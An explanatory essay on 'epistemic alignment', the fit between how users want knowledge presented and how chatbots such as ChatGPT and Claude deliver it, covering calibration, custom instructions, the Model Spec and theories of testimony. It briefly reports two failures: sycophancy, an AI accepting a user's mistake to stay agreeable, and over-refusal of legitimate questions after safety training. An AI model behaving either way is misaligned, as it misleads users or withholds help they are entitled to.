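# Epistemic alignment: why users cannot easily specify how an AI presents knowledge

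## What does it mean to ask an AI to present knowledge in a certain way?

Epistemic alignment is the fit between how a person wants to receive knowledge and how an AI system delivers it. The issue arises with assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions in prose. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 42 percent reported using chatbots to search for information.

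People who look things up often want more than a correct answer. A medical researcher reviewing treatments for kidney disease wants recent peer-reviewed sources. A policy analyst briefing a city council on rent control wants a fair description of the competing views. A patient whose blood test shows raised ferritin, a protein that stores iron, wants to know the likely cause and how certain that explanation is. Each of these is an epistemic preference, which is a wish about how an answer is sourced, qualified, balanced or laid out.

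*Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the examples of the researcher and the analyst to introduce the problem. The patient is an ordinary case too. In the June 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), 20 percent of U.S. adults reported using chatbots to help understand lab results.

The same kind of answer would not suit all three. Twelve journal references would help the researcher but probably overwhelm the patient. Clark and colleagues point out that people sometimes need a deep understanding of an issue and sometimes only a passing familiarity, depending on the circumstances. Drawing on research in educational psychology, they add that people also differ by culture and discipline in what they count as knowledge and how they think it should be verified.

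### Content and presentation

The content of an answer is the set of claims in it. Its presentation covers at least four other things: sourcing (which documents support the claims and whether the reader can get to them), qualification (how firmly each claim is stated), balance (which views appear and how much space each gets), and layout (the order, length and format of the text).

The division between content and presentation is useful, but the two overlap. Suppose the patient reads "Your raised ferritin comes from inflammation" in one version of an answer and "probably comes from inflammation" in another. "Probably" is a qualification, so it belongs to presentation, but it also changes the claim. If the cause turns out to be an inherited iron disorder, the first version was false, while the second may have been a reasonable statement of the odds. Rewording a finished answer is therefore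 not enough to follow the patient's wish about certainty, because the system needs some basis for choosing "probably" over "possibly" or no qualifier.

### How an assistant produces an answer

The core of an assistant is a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Many current models first generate working notes in the same way, and the user may never see them.

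This procedure doesn't require the model to look up claims in a store of verified statements. Without a search tool, the model generates the facts, references and expressions of doubt in an answer from patterns it learned in training. A line such as "I am fairly confident" is generated the same way, and it may or may not reflect how reliable the answer is.

#### What the model receives

Any information about a particular user has to reach the model as input, and the product's software assembles that input from several places.

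| Input | Who supplies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that runs the product, or a developer who builds an application on the model | "Answer questions from patients of our clinic in two sentences." |
| Custom instructions | The user, once, on a settings page | "I review clinical trials. Cite peer-reviewed papers." |
| Memory | The product's software, from earlier conversations or at the user's request | A note that the user works on kidney disease |
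| Retrieved documents | A search tool | Passages from three journal articles |
| Current message, with the conversation so far | The user and the assistant | "Does this drug slow the disease?" |

Custom instructions and memory both persist across conversations, so they are well suited to standing preferences. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026), custom instructions apply to new conversations until the user changes, disables or removes them. Memory holds details that the user explicitly asks the assistant to keep and, if the user has enabled the option, also draws on recent conversations. The user therefore writes all of the custom instructions, while the software helps select what goes into memory. Both add text to the input from which the model generates its answer, and neither retrains the model.

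These texts can conflict. OpenAI addresses such conflicts in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. OpenAI's firm rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. Suppose the patient reaches the assistant through the clinic's website, and the clinic's system prompt calls for two-sentence answers with no percentages. The clinic's instruction then outranks the patient's request for a percentage, and the patient will probably never see that instruction.

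When nobody has given an instruction, the model uses a default, which OpenAI describes as a "best guess" at what the user would want. OpenAI wants some defaults to be easier to change than others. The model may adapt its tone and style to the context, for example by answering a casual question casually. It should depart from its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed, because OpenAI does not want the factual stance of an answer to change unnoticed.

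OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the order of authority is unchanged: developers direct applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. But the company dropped most of its detailed style rules, and the German news article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) adds that style should now depend more on what users prefer. A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations and memories to understand those preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the aim is for models to use good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. More will therefore depend on what the model infers about each of the three users. The researcher may get journal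 articles without asking if the model infers well, but otherwise gets someone else's idea of a good answer and has no written rule to point to.

#### Web retrieval

A model's training data ends at some date, so it doesn't include later papers. Retrieval can supply some of them. The model generates a search query, a search tool runs it and returns pages or passages, and the software adds these to the model's input. The model then generates an answer from the question and the retrieved texts, often with links.

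Search is a large improvement for the medical researcher, since it brings in recent work and provides sources the reader can open. But the request can also fail in new ways. The search tool may return a hospital's press release and miss the paper behind it. The full paper may be behind a paywall, so the model receives only the abstract. Even with the right document in its input, a model can generate a sentence that the document does not support, because the retrieved text influences the answer but does not fully determine it.

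#### Preference training

After its first training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions in a helpful way, so developers train it further. In one common method, called preference training, human raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers train a second model to imitate those choices, use it to score many new answers, and adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process produces many of the assistant's defaults, including the usual length of its answers, their warmth, and their amount of hedging (wording that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "some argue").

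The "preferences" here belong to the raters, or to whoever wrote the raters' guidelines, not to the patient or the analyst. Raters can also reward only what they notice. A rater with a few minutes per comparison may favour an answer with a neat row of references without opening any of them. Training on such choices makes answers more likely to look well sourced, but it improves the sourcing itself only to the extent that the two are correlated.

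#### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If a system labels a hundred answers "80 percent sure" and about eighty are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If sixty are right, it is overconfident, and if ninety-five are right, it is underconfident. A system can be well calibrated without being knowledgeable. For example, one that guesses at yes-or-no questions and labels every guess "50 percent sure" would be well calibrated but useless. Calibration is harder to judge when confidence is expressed in words rather than numbers, because one reader may take "probably" to mean 60 percent and another 90 percent.

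Abstention means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Clark and colleagues include both replies that a question has no available answer and replies that the assistant is unwilling to continue. If the assistant told the patient that a single ferritin value cannot establish the cause, that would be an abstention of the first kind, and quite possibly the best answer it could give.

How often a system should abstain depends on which mistake is worse. The philosopher Alvin Goldman distinguished error (holding a false belief) from ignorance (lacking a true one), and abstaining reduces the risk of error but increases the risk of ignorance. An assistant that replied only when it was 95 percent sure would seldom mislead the patient, but it would leave many questions open that it could have answered correctly. Clark and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2024 which found that models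 often refused legitimate questions, especially after safety-focused training. Those studies concern older models, so they show that the failure can occur but are weak evidence of how often it occurs now.

### The gap between the wish and the answer

Users face three difficulties in getting an answer that satisfies an epistemic preference. They cannot easily state the preference, the system may not follow it, and they cannot easily check whether it did. Clark and colleagues call the resulting mismatch between preference and answer the epistemic alignment problem and build a framework of ten challenges around it.

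A request about how to present knowledge is easy to type but hard to make precise. In "recent peer-reviewed sources", recent could mean the past year or the past ten. Peer review takes months, so the newest findings often exist only as preprints, papers released before review, and the researcher's two conditions then conflict. The analyst's "fairly" might call for equal space for each view on rent control or for space in proportion to the evidence. The patient who asks "how sure?" may want to know how strong the research is in general, or how well it applies to their own case. A librarian or doctor would clear this up with a question or two. An assistant can also ask, but the user still has to recognise that the request was ambiguous. Clark and colleagues observe that conversation in natural language can mask the expertise that effective use requires, and the products they examined, ChatGPT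 and Claude, had no dedicated control for citation standards, uncertainty or balance.

A model may not follow even a clear request, because the request competes with the system prompt, any search results and habits from preference training. AI companies have a similar problem with their own rules. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", partly because training can lag behind changes to the document, can teach unintended behaviour and cannot cover every situation. This statement is about OpenAI's rules, so it doesn't show how often models fail to follow users' requests. Unlike OpenAI, the analyst can't retrain the model and can only reword the request.

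A preference is hardest to check when it concerns something the answer leaves out. The medical researcher has the easiest task of the three, since anyone can look up a reference's date and journal. But checking whether the paper supports the claim requires reading it, and checking whether the answer left out a better paper requires a literature search, which is the work the researcher hoped to avoid. The analyst can count the views in the answer but cannot tell how many are missing without already knowing the debate. Clark and colleagues describe the danger with a term from the philosopher Jeroen de Ridder, "illusions of understanding," which means the impression of having investigated a matter thoroughly when the method was shallow.

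The patient is in a worse position, because calibration is a property of many answers taken together and the patient has only one, about a single blood test. If that answer gives an 80 percent chance that inflammation is the cause and the cause turns out to be something else, the figure may still have been sound, since one in five such answers should turn out wrong. Even if the cause is inflammation, the figure may have been a lucky guess. An evaluator with a thousand questions and their correct answers could tell the difference. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 95 percent of the people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but this is poor evidence of calibration, because an overconfident answer can seem just as helpful as a well-calibrated one to a reader who can't tell them apart.

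## What is epistemic alignment, and how has it been defined?

"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is and how people acquire it. Researchers use "epistemic alignment" in several senses. The sense that concerns users' preferences, like those of the medical researcher, the policy analyst and the patient, comes from a paper by Clark and three colleagues at the University of Washington. They posted it in April 2025 and later published it through the Conference on Language Modeling. In it, they also study instructions that users shared on Reddit, audit ChatGPT and Claude, and propose a new kind of interface.

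### Three dimensions and ten challenges

Clark and colleagues sort epistemic preferences into three dimensions. Epistemic responsibility covers the practices that lead to accurate knowledge and how the user and the system should share that work. Epistemic personalization covers the different ways people like to investigate a question. Testimonial reliability covers the help readers get in deciding whether to accept an answer on someone else's word. Across these dimensions, they identify ten challenges in communicating a preference to a language model.

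| Dimension | Challenge | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Reducing prompting expertise | Good answers do not depend on knowing clever ways to word a request. |
| Responsibility | Well-calibrated abstention | The assistant declines to answer neither too often nor too seldom. |
| Responsibility | Range of viewpoints | The answer includes the relevant perspectives. |
| Responsibility | Hedging language | The answer is not so neutral that it hides which position has more support. |
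| Personalization | Identifying frame dependence | The answer fits the user's culture or situation. Eating with the left hand is impolite in India and acceptable in many other places. |
| Personalization | Ambiguity resolution | The assistant clears up questions that have several valid answers, such as how to make a secure password. |
| Personalization | User attributes | The answer takes account of the user's background and needs. |
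| Personalization | Minimizing sycophancy | The assistant does not accept a user's mistake in order to stay agreeable. |
| Reliability | Effective routing | The assistant uses or recommends a better tool where one exists, such as code for a calculation. |
| Reliability | Citation and reference verification | Cited sources exist, are accessible, support the claim and are themselves reliable. |

This grouping follows the paper's discussion. The caption to its overview diagram instead divides the ten challenges into groups of three, four and three, so the two groupings place at least one challenge differently.

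Addressing some of the challenges can make others worse. An assistant that learns more about the policy analyst can choose better examples for the city council, but it can also learn which conclusion about rent control the analyst hopes to hear. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that personalization can make answers more sycophantic as well as more relevant.

The list also mixes goals that depend on a user's preferences with goals that everyone shares. People can reasonably differ over how many viewpoints they want, so a missing viewpoint may be a mismatch with one user's preference. But nobody wants a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, and explaining what is wrong with one doesn't require a theory of preferences.

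Routing falls somewhere between. To compare sources of information, Clark and colleagues borrow criteria from the philosopher Don Fallis, including reliability (how likely a given claim is to be true), power (how wide a range of questions the source can answer) and speed. They argue that few libraries or search engines can match language models on power and speed, so the main reason to use another source is reliability. They also think companies could choose the tool for users with little loss of freedom. That seems right for arithmetic but is less clear for the medical researcher, who may have professional reasons for wanting a particular database searched.

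### The profile and the distance

Clark and colleagues express the mismatch between preference and answer mathematically. They write a user's epistemic profile as E = ⟨r, p, t⟩, with one component for each of the three dimensions.

- r is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the user's position on the error-ignorance trade-off. At 0, the user wants to avoid false information even if the answer leaves a lot out. At 1, the user wants the widest coverage even if some of it is false.
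- p is a partial order over possible responses, meaning a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. The patient may prefer a short plain answer to a long technical one and have no opinion about bullet points.
- t is a list of ones and zeros. Each entry records whether the user wants a particular aid for judging the answer, such as citations.

The system has a profile with the same three components. The alignment problem occurs when d(E_user, E_system) > θ, where d is the distance between the profiles and θ is the largest acceptable distance.

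The paper does not define d or give a value for θ. An invented example shows why the definition of d matters. Suppose the possible aids are citations, a confidence figure and a rating of each source's reputation, and a cautious user wants the first two. Two systems are available, and the example ignores p for simplicity.

| | r | Citations | Confidence figure | Reputation rating | Gap in r | Share of aids that differ |
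|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
| System A | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| System B | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 3/3 |

A simple definition of d is a weighted average of the last two columns. With equal weights, system A is at a distance of 0.58 and system B at 0.55, so B is the better match. If the gap in r gets a weight of 0.25 and the aids get 0.75, A is at 0.63 and B at 0.78, so A is better. The ranking reverses when the weight on r is about 0.45. The weights can also determine whether there is a problem. If θ is 0.6, both systems are acceptable under equal weights, but neither is under the second set.

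The two calculations differ only in their weights. How much someone cares about caution compared with citations is itself an epistemic preference, but the profile has no component for it. A system that was closer on every component would win under any weights. When each system is better at something, as here, the user can't see the choice they need to make from a single number. It would be more useful to tell them that A is too willing to risk error and that B gives no citations.

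Other choices matter just as much. The calculation above treats an unwanted reputation rating as equal to a missing citation, though most people could ignore the rating more easily than they could find the citation. Adding p is even harder. One could count the pairs of responses that the user and the system rank in opposite ways, but the number of possible responses is practically unlimited, so somebody would have to decide which ones to compare and how to treat unranked pairs. A single r per user is also too simple, because the patient might want a wide list of possible causes of raised ferritin and a very cautious statement about which one applies.

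Even a well-defined distance would measure how well a system fits the user, not how accurate it is. A system could share the user's r of 0.2 and still be bad at recognising which of its claims are false. Clark and colleagues say that the objective is not to satisfy preferences regardless of the consequences, since this could produce sycophancy or harmful content. The formula works best as a vocabulary for describing where a mismatch lies, and does not yet measure one.

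### Error and ignorance

The idea behind r comes from Alvin Goldman, who helped establish social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from and with one another. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) proposed evaluating social practices by whether they increase or decrease people's possession of truth. In *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, Goldman (2004) asks how far patterns of communication promote knowledge and how far they promote "ignorance or error".

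The theory can assign scores to these outcomes. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson, 2011) describes a simple version from Goldman's work in which a true belief scores 1, a false belief scores 0 and withholding judgment scores 0.5. If a claim has a probability q of being true, believing it scores q on average, so believing scores higher than withholding whenever q is above 0.5. Under these scores, the patient should believe a diagnosis that is 51 percent likely, which many patients would find reckless.

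Goldman finds the idea clearer when applied to degrees of belief. If the patient's confidence that inflammation is the cause rises from 0.4 to 0.8, that is a gain if the belief is true and an equal loss if it is false. A qualified answer can therefore give the patient something between a firm belief and no opinion.

William James had already suggested that people might weigh the two risks differently in *The Will to Believe* (1896), where he gave would-be knowers two commandments: "Believe truth! Shun error!" He held that how a person balances them expresses their "passional" nature, meaning their hopes and fears. He was arguing against W. K. Clifford, who thought it better to suspend judgment indefinitely than to believe on insufficient evidence. James compared this to a general telling soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

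But James advised waiting for the evidence, rather than being bold, when nothing forces a decision, which he thought was almost always the case in science. A medical researcher can usually wait, but a patient who has to decide this week whether to start a treatment may not be able to.

Richard Pettigrew's *Jamesian Epistemology Formalised* (2015) turns the two commandments into a formal theory. In the basic calculation, a true belief is worth R, a false belief is worth −W, and suspending judgment is worth 0. Believing a claim that has probability q of being true is then worth qR − (1 − q)W on average, which is better than suspending judgment when q is greater than W/(R + W). Someone who considers a false belief four times as bad as a true belief is good should therefore believe only claims that are more than 80 percent likely.

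This suggests defining r as R/(R + W), the share of the total weight that falls on gaining truth, although Clark and colleagues do not propose this definition. The minimum probability for stating a claim is then 1 − r. The user in the example has an r of 0.2, and so wants claims that are at least 80 percent likely. The minimum is 70 percent for system B and 30 percent for system A. A minimum of 30 percent is reasonable for a list of possible causes, but not for flat statements, because a claim and its denial could both meet it.

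The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the Jamesian model reduces belief to a probability above a threshold, which has well-known problems. One of them appears in long answers. If an answer contains twenty independent claims and each is 95 percent likely, the chance that all twenty are true is only about 36 percent. A user could set a strict standard for each claim and still receive an answer that probably contains a mistake. Designers who use r in a product would have to decide whether r limits errors per claim or per answer.

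The purpose of r also differs from that of its source. Goldman uses truth as the standard for judging a practice, whatever the people involved would like. Clark and colleagues make the balance between error and ignorance a personal setting, which is closer to James's view. The two approaches are partly compatible, because users could choose how much risk of error to accept and an evaluator could then check whether the system keeps to that level.

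### Aims, standards and the work of inquiry

The personalization dimension draws on research in educational psychology on epistemic cognition, which is how people think about knowledge and how to get it. Clark and colleagues use a framework by Clark Chinn and Ronald Rinehart that divides a person's approach into aims, ideals and reliable processes. An aim is what the person wants to achieve, such as a true belief or an understanding of a debate. An ideal is a standard for judging whether they have achieved it. A reliable process is a method for achieving it.

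The medical researcher's aim might be to know whether a drug slows kidney disease, with peer-reviewed evidence as the ideal and a systematic search as the process. The analyst may want citations too, but mainly so that council members can see where the figures came from. Their entries in t would be identical, but a reference to a good newspaper summary might serve the analyst and be useless to the researcher. The profile records what users want to see in an answer, but not why they want it. Users can also be wrong about processes, for example by believing that asking the same model three times reliably checks a fact.

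To find the ten challenges, Clark and colleagues worked through a list of tasks that Jeroen de Ridder, building on the philosopher Christopher Hookway, considers necessary for good inquiry. The inquirer has to:

- pose good questions;
- find good strategies for answering them;
- recognise when they have an answer;
- assess the quality of the evidence;
- judge whether they have considered most of the relevant lines of investigation.

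De Ridder offers them as a safeguard against illusions of understanding. The paper connects its challenges to four of the tasks. For example, it links prompting and abstention to posing questions, and citations to assessing evidence. It does not explicitly connect any challenge to recognising when one has an answer. This gap is significant because a fluent reply that looks complete gives the patient an obvious place to stop. None of the profile's three components would record a wish such as "tell me if I should keep looking".

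### Does a model's answer count as testimony?

People learn much of what they know from others, such as the results of a medical trial they read about but did not run. Philosophers call this kind of learning testimony, and Clark and colleagues, citing Jennifer Lackey, note that it requires trust in the speaker. They suggest that readers go through a similar process with a language model. Citations, confidence figures and the other entries in t are meant to help readers decide how much to trust the model.

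Philosophers disagree about what entitles a listener to believe testimony. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Bell (2026) describes the question as whether testimony is a basic source of justification or gets its justification from more basic sources. Reductionists take the second view. They think a listener needs independent support, such as experience of the speaker being right, and is gullible to trust without it. Anti-reductionists think a listener may accept what someone says unless there is a reason to doubt it. They can point out that nobody has time to check more than a small part of what they have learned from others, and that children learn from their parents long before they can assess anyone's reliability.

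Clark and colleagues cite Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson for the anti-reductionist position. They suggest that readers probably treat answers without citations in this way, accepting them if nothing seems wrong. This is a plausible guess about behaviour, but whether readers are justified in doing so depends partly on whether the answers are testimony at all.

The main argument that AI outputs are not testimony is that testifying, on most accounts, requires an intention to communicate, which is a mental state. Bell presumes that current AI systems lack mental states, but acknowledges that some philosophers are more open to the possibility. Bell also cites Lackey's 2008 book as a possible exception to the usual definition of testimony. If the usual definition is right, reading a model's answer is more like reading a thermometer than listening to a doctor, and people normally want some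 evidence that a thermometer works.

The opposing argument is that model outputs serve the same function as testimony, because they state things in ordinary language, respond to questions and have a track record, and people learn from them. The philosopher Ori Freiman has proposed a separate category, "AI-testimony", for outputs that convey a proposition, come from an algorithm with no human directly involved, and seem to the reader like human testimony. Bell objects with the case of a student who generates several essays, picks one and submits it. The professor may learn something from the essay, but it might not qualify as AI-testimony because a human selected it.

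Bell instead proposes treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier when answering a particular question, unless the two differ in a way that matters to that question. For example, someone choosing between human experts would look at their past accuracy, their possible biases and whether other experts agree. The same evidence is relevant when choosing between two AI systems that disagree about ferritin, and whether the systems have intentions doesn't matter to that choice.

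The approach gives less support to default trust. Bell lists sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of a mistake among the human characteristics that AI systems lack. If people may trust strangers by default because strangers are usually sincere and have something to lose, that reason does not apply to a language model. An anti-reductionist could answer that default trust is justified for anything that is generally reliable. But the reader would then need evidence that this model is generally reliable on this subject, which is the independent support that reductionists want. The patient therefore has good reason to want help judging an answer, whichever theory of testimony is correct.

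Citations introduce human testifiers, the people who wrote the cited papers, so the reader has to ask whether the model has reported them faithfully. A one in t for "citations" records only that the user wants citations.

### Other meanings of the phrase

Several authors use "epistemic alignment" without any reference to a user's preferences. *The Polite Liar* (2025) has the closest alternative definition, which calls a model epistemically aligned when the force of its assertions is proportional to the evidence for them. This rule applies to every answer. Suppose the patient writes, "Just tell me the cause, no maybes", and the evidence makes inflammation 80 percent likely. The answer "It's inflammation" satisfies the patient's stated preference but breaks the rule. A system built to follow the rule would therefore have to refuse some requests that a preference-based system would grant.

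A literature survey, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), identifies 17 papers that treat alignment as reliability in conversation. In these papers, an aligned model stays factual, avoids contradicting itself and remains consistent over many turns. According to the survey, this work implicitly assumes that users want these properties. The assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't help with preferences that vary between users.

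Other uses of the term concern agreement between beliefs. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a team of software agents searches a grid for a target, and epistemic alignment is the similarity of their beliefs about where it is. The measure compares the agents' probability distributions pair by pair and averages the differences. Agents with identical distributions are perfectly aligned even if they are all 90 percent sure of the same wrong square, so the paper measures accuracy separately. *Dynamic Epistemic Friction in Dialogue* (2025) measures how easily a listener can absorb a new claim. Alignment is the share of the possibilities the listener considers open in which the claim is true and the evidence fits. It can be high simply because the listener already agreed.

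### Boge's problem: objectives and research aims

Boge (2026), in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, uses almost the same name as Clark and colleagues for a problem in the philosophy of science. The problem is how to make a machine-learning system's training objective fit the epistemic values of the research in which scientists use the system. The objective is usually a loss function, a formula that scores how far the system's outputs are from the desired ones. Training adjusts the system to reduce this score.

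The definition depends on a distinction between final and instrumental values. A final value is something scientists want for its own sake, and Boge's candidates are truth, knowledge and understanding. Simplicity and accurate prediction are instrumental values because they help scientists reach those ends. Which final value comes first depends on the research context, and an objective is misaligned if it does not serve that value.

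Boge's main example is AlphaFold2, a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists usually divide the protein-folding problem into three questions: which forces determine the structure, how proteins fold so quickly, and how to work out the structure from the sequence. AlphaFold2 answers only the third. The main part of its loss function measures the distance between atoms in the predicted and real structures. Other parts reward geometric accuracy or the recovery of evolutionary information, but no part of the function requires the system to represent the mechanism of folding. The objective is therefore misaligned with the field's aim if that aim is to understand the mechanism.

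Boge calls this level-one misalignment, in which researchers knowingly give up a final value for an instrumental one, and does not find it very worrying. AlphaFold2 still produced knowledge of protein structures, and its objective was right for the narrower task of structure prediction. A 2022 study by James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov suggests that the system learned something about the mechanism anyway. When they gave it single sequences with decoy structures, and no evolutionary information, its confidence still closely tracked how near each decoy was to the real structure. They concluded that it had learned an approximate energy function, a rule for which shapes a protein is likely to take.

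Level-two misalignment is worse because nobody intends it. Particle physicists trained networks to compress and reconstruct images of known particle jets, expecting bad reconstructions to indicate new physics. The method looked promising until a 2021 study swapped the ordinary and anomalous images, and the network stopped detecting anomalies. Its loss function had rewarded reconstructing bright pixels, and the earlier "anomalies" had stood out because those images were more complex.

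Whether AlphaFold2's objective is misaligned depends on how broadly one defines the research context. It is misaligned for protein folding as a whole, but not for structure prediction. Similarly, the judgment based on d depended on the weights. In both cases, someone has to choose the standard before anyone can say whether a system meets it.

Under both definitions, a system can be accurate and still fail to give people the kind of knowledge they are seeking. In both accounts, people can also mistake this failure for success. The physicists believed that they had a detector for new phenomena, and a chatbot user may likewise believe that a quick exchange was a thorough investigation. The definitions differ over whose standard counts. Clark and colleagues use the individual user's, which can vary from person to person, whereas Boge ties the standard to a research context, so an individual scientist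 can be mistaken about it.

The same system can therefore have an alignment problem under one definition and not the other. A biologist who wants only a predicted structure and a confidence estimate gets both from AlphaFold2, so there is no problem in the first sense. In Boge's sense, the problem remains as long as the biologist's field is trying to understand how proteins fold. The remedies also differ. A better settings page could help the patient ask for a confidence figure, but it could not add a folding mechanism to AlphaFold2's training objective.

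## What do users ask for, and what can they set?

People often put several requests into one set of custom instructions. Clark and colleagues studied instructions posted on Reddit and examined the settings that ChatGPT and Claude offered in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their settings, and OpenAI has rewritten its rules about what users may change.

### Custom instructions on Reddit

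The team searched four subreddits about AI products for posts from the previous two years that mentioned custom instructions or personalization. They kept direct replies longer than 100 characters, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract any instruction from each reply. This produced 128 instructions.

A larger model, GPT-4o, then labelled them. Its prompt listed the ten challenges with a short definition of each. Whenever the model found a challenge in an instruction, it had to copy out the relevant words and give a brief reason. Two human experts checked the labels. By this count, 92.1 percent of the instructions addressed at least one challenge and 80.3 percent addressed several. (The percentages correspond to 117 and 102 instructions out of 127, so one of the 128 probably dropped out of the count.)

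| Wish | Example |
|---|---|
| Sources | "Always strengthen claims with credible citations, renowned studies, or expert opinions" |
| Abstention | "If you cannot provide an accurate answer with high confidence, you state this" |
| Viewpoints | "provide varied viewpoints to offer a well-rounded understanding" |
| Less hedging | "Avoid Morality Advice and Qualifiers" |
| Less sycophancy | "have interesting opinions (that don't have to be the same as mine)" |
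| Clarification | "Ask me relevant questions to get a better answer" |
| Tools | "For tasks demanding any sort of accuracy, utilize code" |

Some instructions are much easier to check than others. One user asked for links to any legislation the model cited, and named Cornell Law and Justia, two free legal websites, as substitutes when there was no official source. Anyone can see whether a link goes to one of those sites. A request for "credible citations" is harder to check because it doesn't specify what counts as credible, so the reader has to work out what standard the model used.

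#### How much the study shows

Clark and colleagues found examples of all ten challenges and call this "strong empirical validation" of their framework. But the prompt gave GPT-4o only those ten categories, so the labelling could not have revealed an eleventh. Some categories are also very broad. "User attributes" covers any text that helps the model understand the user's context, needs or characteristics, and many people write custom instructions for that purpose. In a harder test, people would group the instructions without seeing the list, and researchers would then compare those groups with the ten challenges.

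Several of the published examples fit their labels badly. The hedging language challenge concerns answers that are too neutral, but one instruction listed under it is that ChatGPT "must remain neutral and provide objective responses". One example under prompting expertise is a user's remark about keeping favourite prompts in a browser extension, not an instruction. The rest of the labels probably include similar mismatches, since even the examples chosen for publication do.

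The human check is only partly reassuring, despite its high score. The two experts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is calculated as κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each expert approved 90 percent of the labels at random, they would agree on 82 percent of them. At that approval rate, a kappa of 0.89 would require agreement on about 98 percent. The experts therefore agreed closely, but they were reviewing finished labels, and a reviewer may accept a plausible label that they would never have chosen themselves. Kappa also doesn't measure how often the labels were right, since two reviewers can agree on a mistake.

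The sample also limits the conclusions. People who discuss custom instructions on Reddit are enthusiasts, so the percentages cannot be extended to all chatbot users. The search terms in the paper's appendix require the word "ChatGPT", which probably left out many Claude users. Clark and colleagues treat the "independent emergence" of similar instructions as support for the framework, yet they also describe a "prompt sharing folklore" in which people copy prompts from others they trust. If some of the 128 posters copied from one another, their instructions were not independent.

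The study is better evidence that these wishes exist than that they are common. None of the instructions used the word "sycophancy", but many asked the model to challenge or disagree with the user.

### Three folk theories

Clark and colleagues also found three recurring "folk theories", or informal beliefs about how a model works and how to control it. They did not test whether instructions based on these theories work.

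The most common theory is that a model has bad habits which the user must forbid one by one. One instruction is "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level", and another forbids emojis and forced attempts to sound casual. One user told the model, partly in capitals, never to mention American units such as Fahrenheit or miles. The theory is partly right, since preference training does give models habits, but those habits change when the company updates the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy answers. After that update, a user who had already written "keep it short, no bullet points" might have received answers that were too short.

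A ban can also remove something useful. If the patient tells the AI to "skip disclaimers," it might leave out both the stock reminder to see a doctor and the warning that a single ferritin value can't establish a cause.

Other users assign the model an expert persona, with instructions such as "Act as the most qualified expert in the given subject." Clark and colleagues point out that this seems to set a context for ambiguous questions, reduce the need for clever wording and imply a range of viewpoints. That range is often just one person's viewpoint, which would be a loss for the policy analyst, since a landlords' lawyer and a housing economist are both experts on rent control and may disagree about it.

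A persona may help by making the model more likely to draw on technical material it has already learned, though it adds no documents to the model's input and no facts to its training. It could also make an answer sound as confident as an expert's without making it more accurate.

The third theory is that the model is a machine with adjustable settings. One user defined a verbosity scale on which V=1 meant brief replies, V=2 detailed answers and V=3 in-depth discussion. Another wrote "temperature: 0.2" for coding and data analysis. Unlike the temperature instruction, the verbosity scale is shorthand for an ordinary request, because the user explained in words what each number means.

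Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness the software uses when it picks the next word. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes a message format in which settings have their own field, separate from the text, and only messages from OpenAI and developers can include that field. A user who types "temperature: 0.2" therefore only adds text to the model's input. The model may respond in a drier or more careful style, but the software will pick words with the same randomness as before.

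To run a controlled test of any of these theories, a researcher would ask a model the same questions with and without the instruction, many times each, because answers vary anyway. The researcher could then count disclaimers to test a ban on them, check answers against an answer key to test a persona, or compare answers with one another to see whether the temperature instruction made them more alike. Someone who tries an instruction once can't separate its effect from ordinary variation, which may be one reason people keep sharing instructions that do nothing.

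### The settings in early 2025

For their audit, Clark and colleagues had two expert annotators go through public documents from OpenAI and Anthropic and mark the passages that addressed each challenge. The OpenAI documents were the February 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT's release notes and the GPT-4.5 system card, a report on the model's testing and safety. The Anthropic documents were the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card and Claude's release notes.

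The annotators found guidance on all ten challenges in the Model Spec. For example, OpenAI wanted its models to describe significant views fairly, to keep refusals to about a sentence and not to change their stance just to agree with the user. The Model Spec had less guidance on verifying citations and adapting to a user's culture. Anthropic's documents covered sycophancy and invented citations but contained little about hedging or the range of viewpoints.

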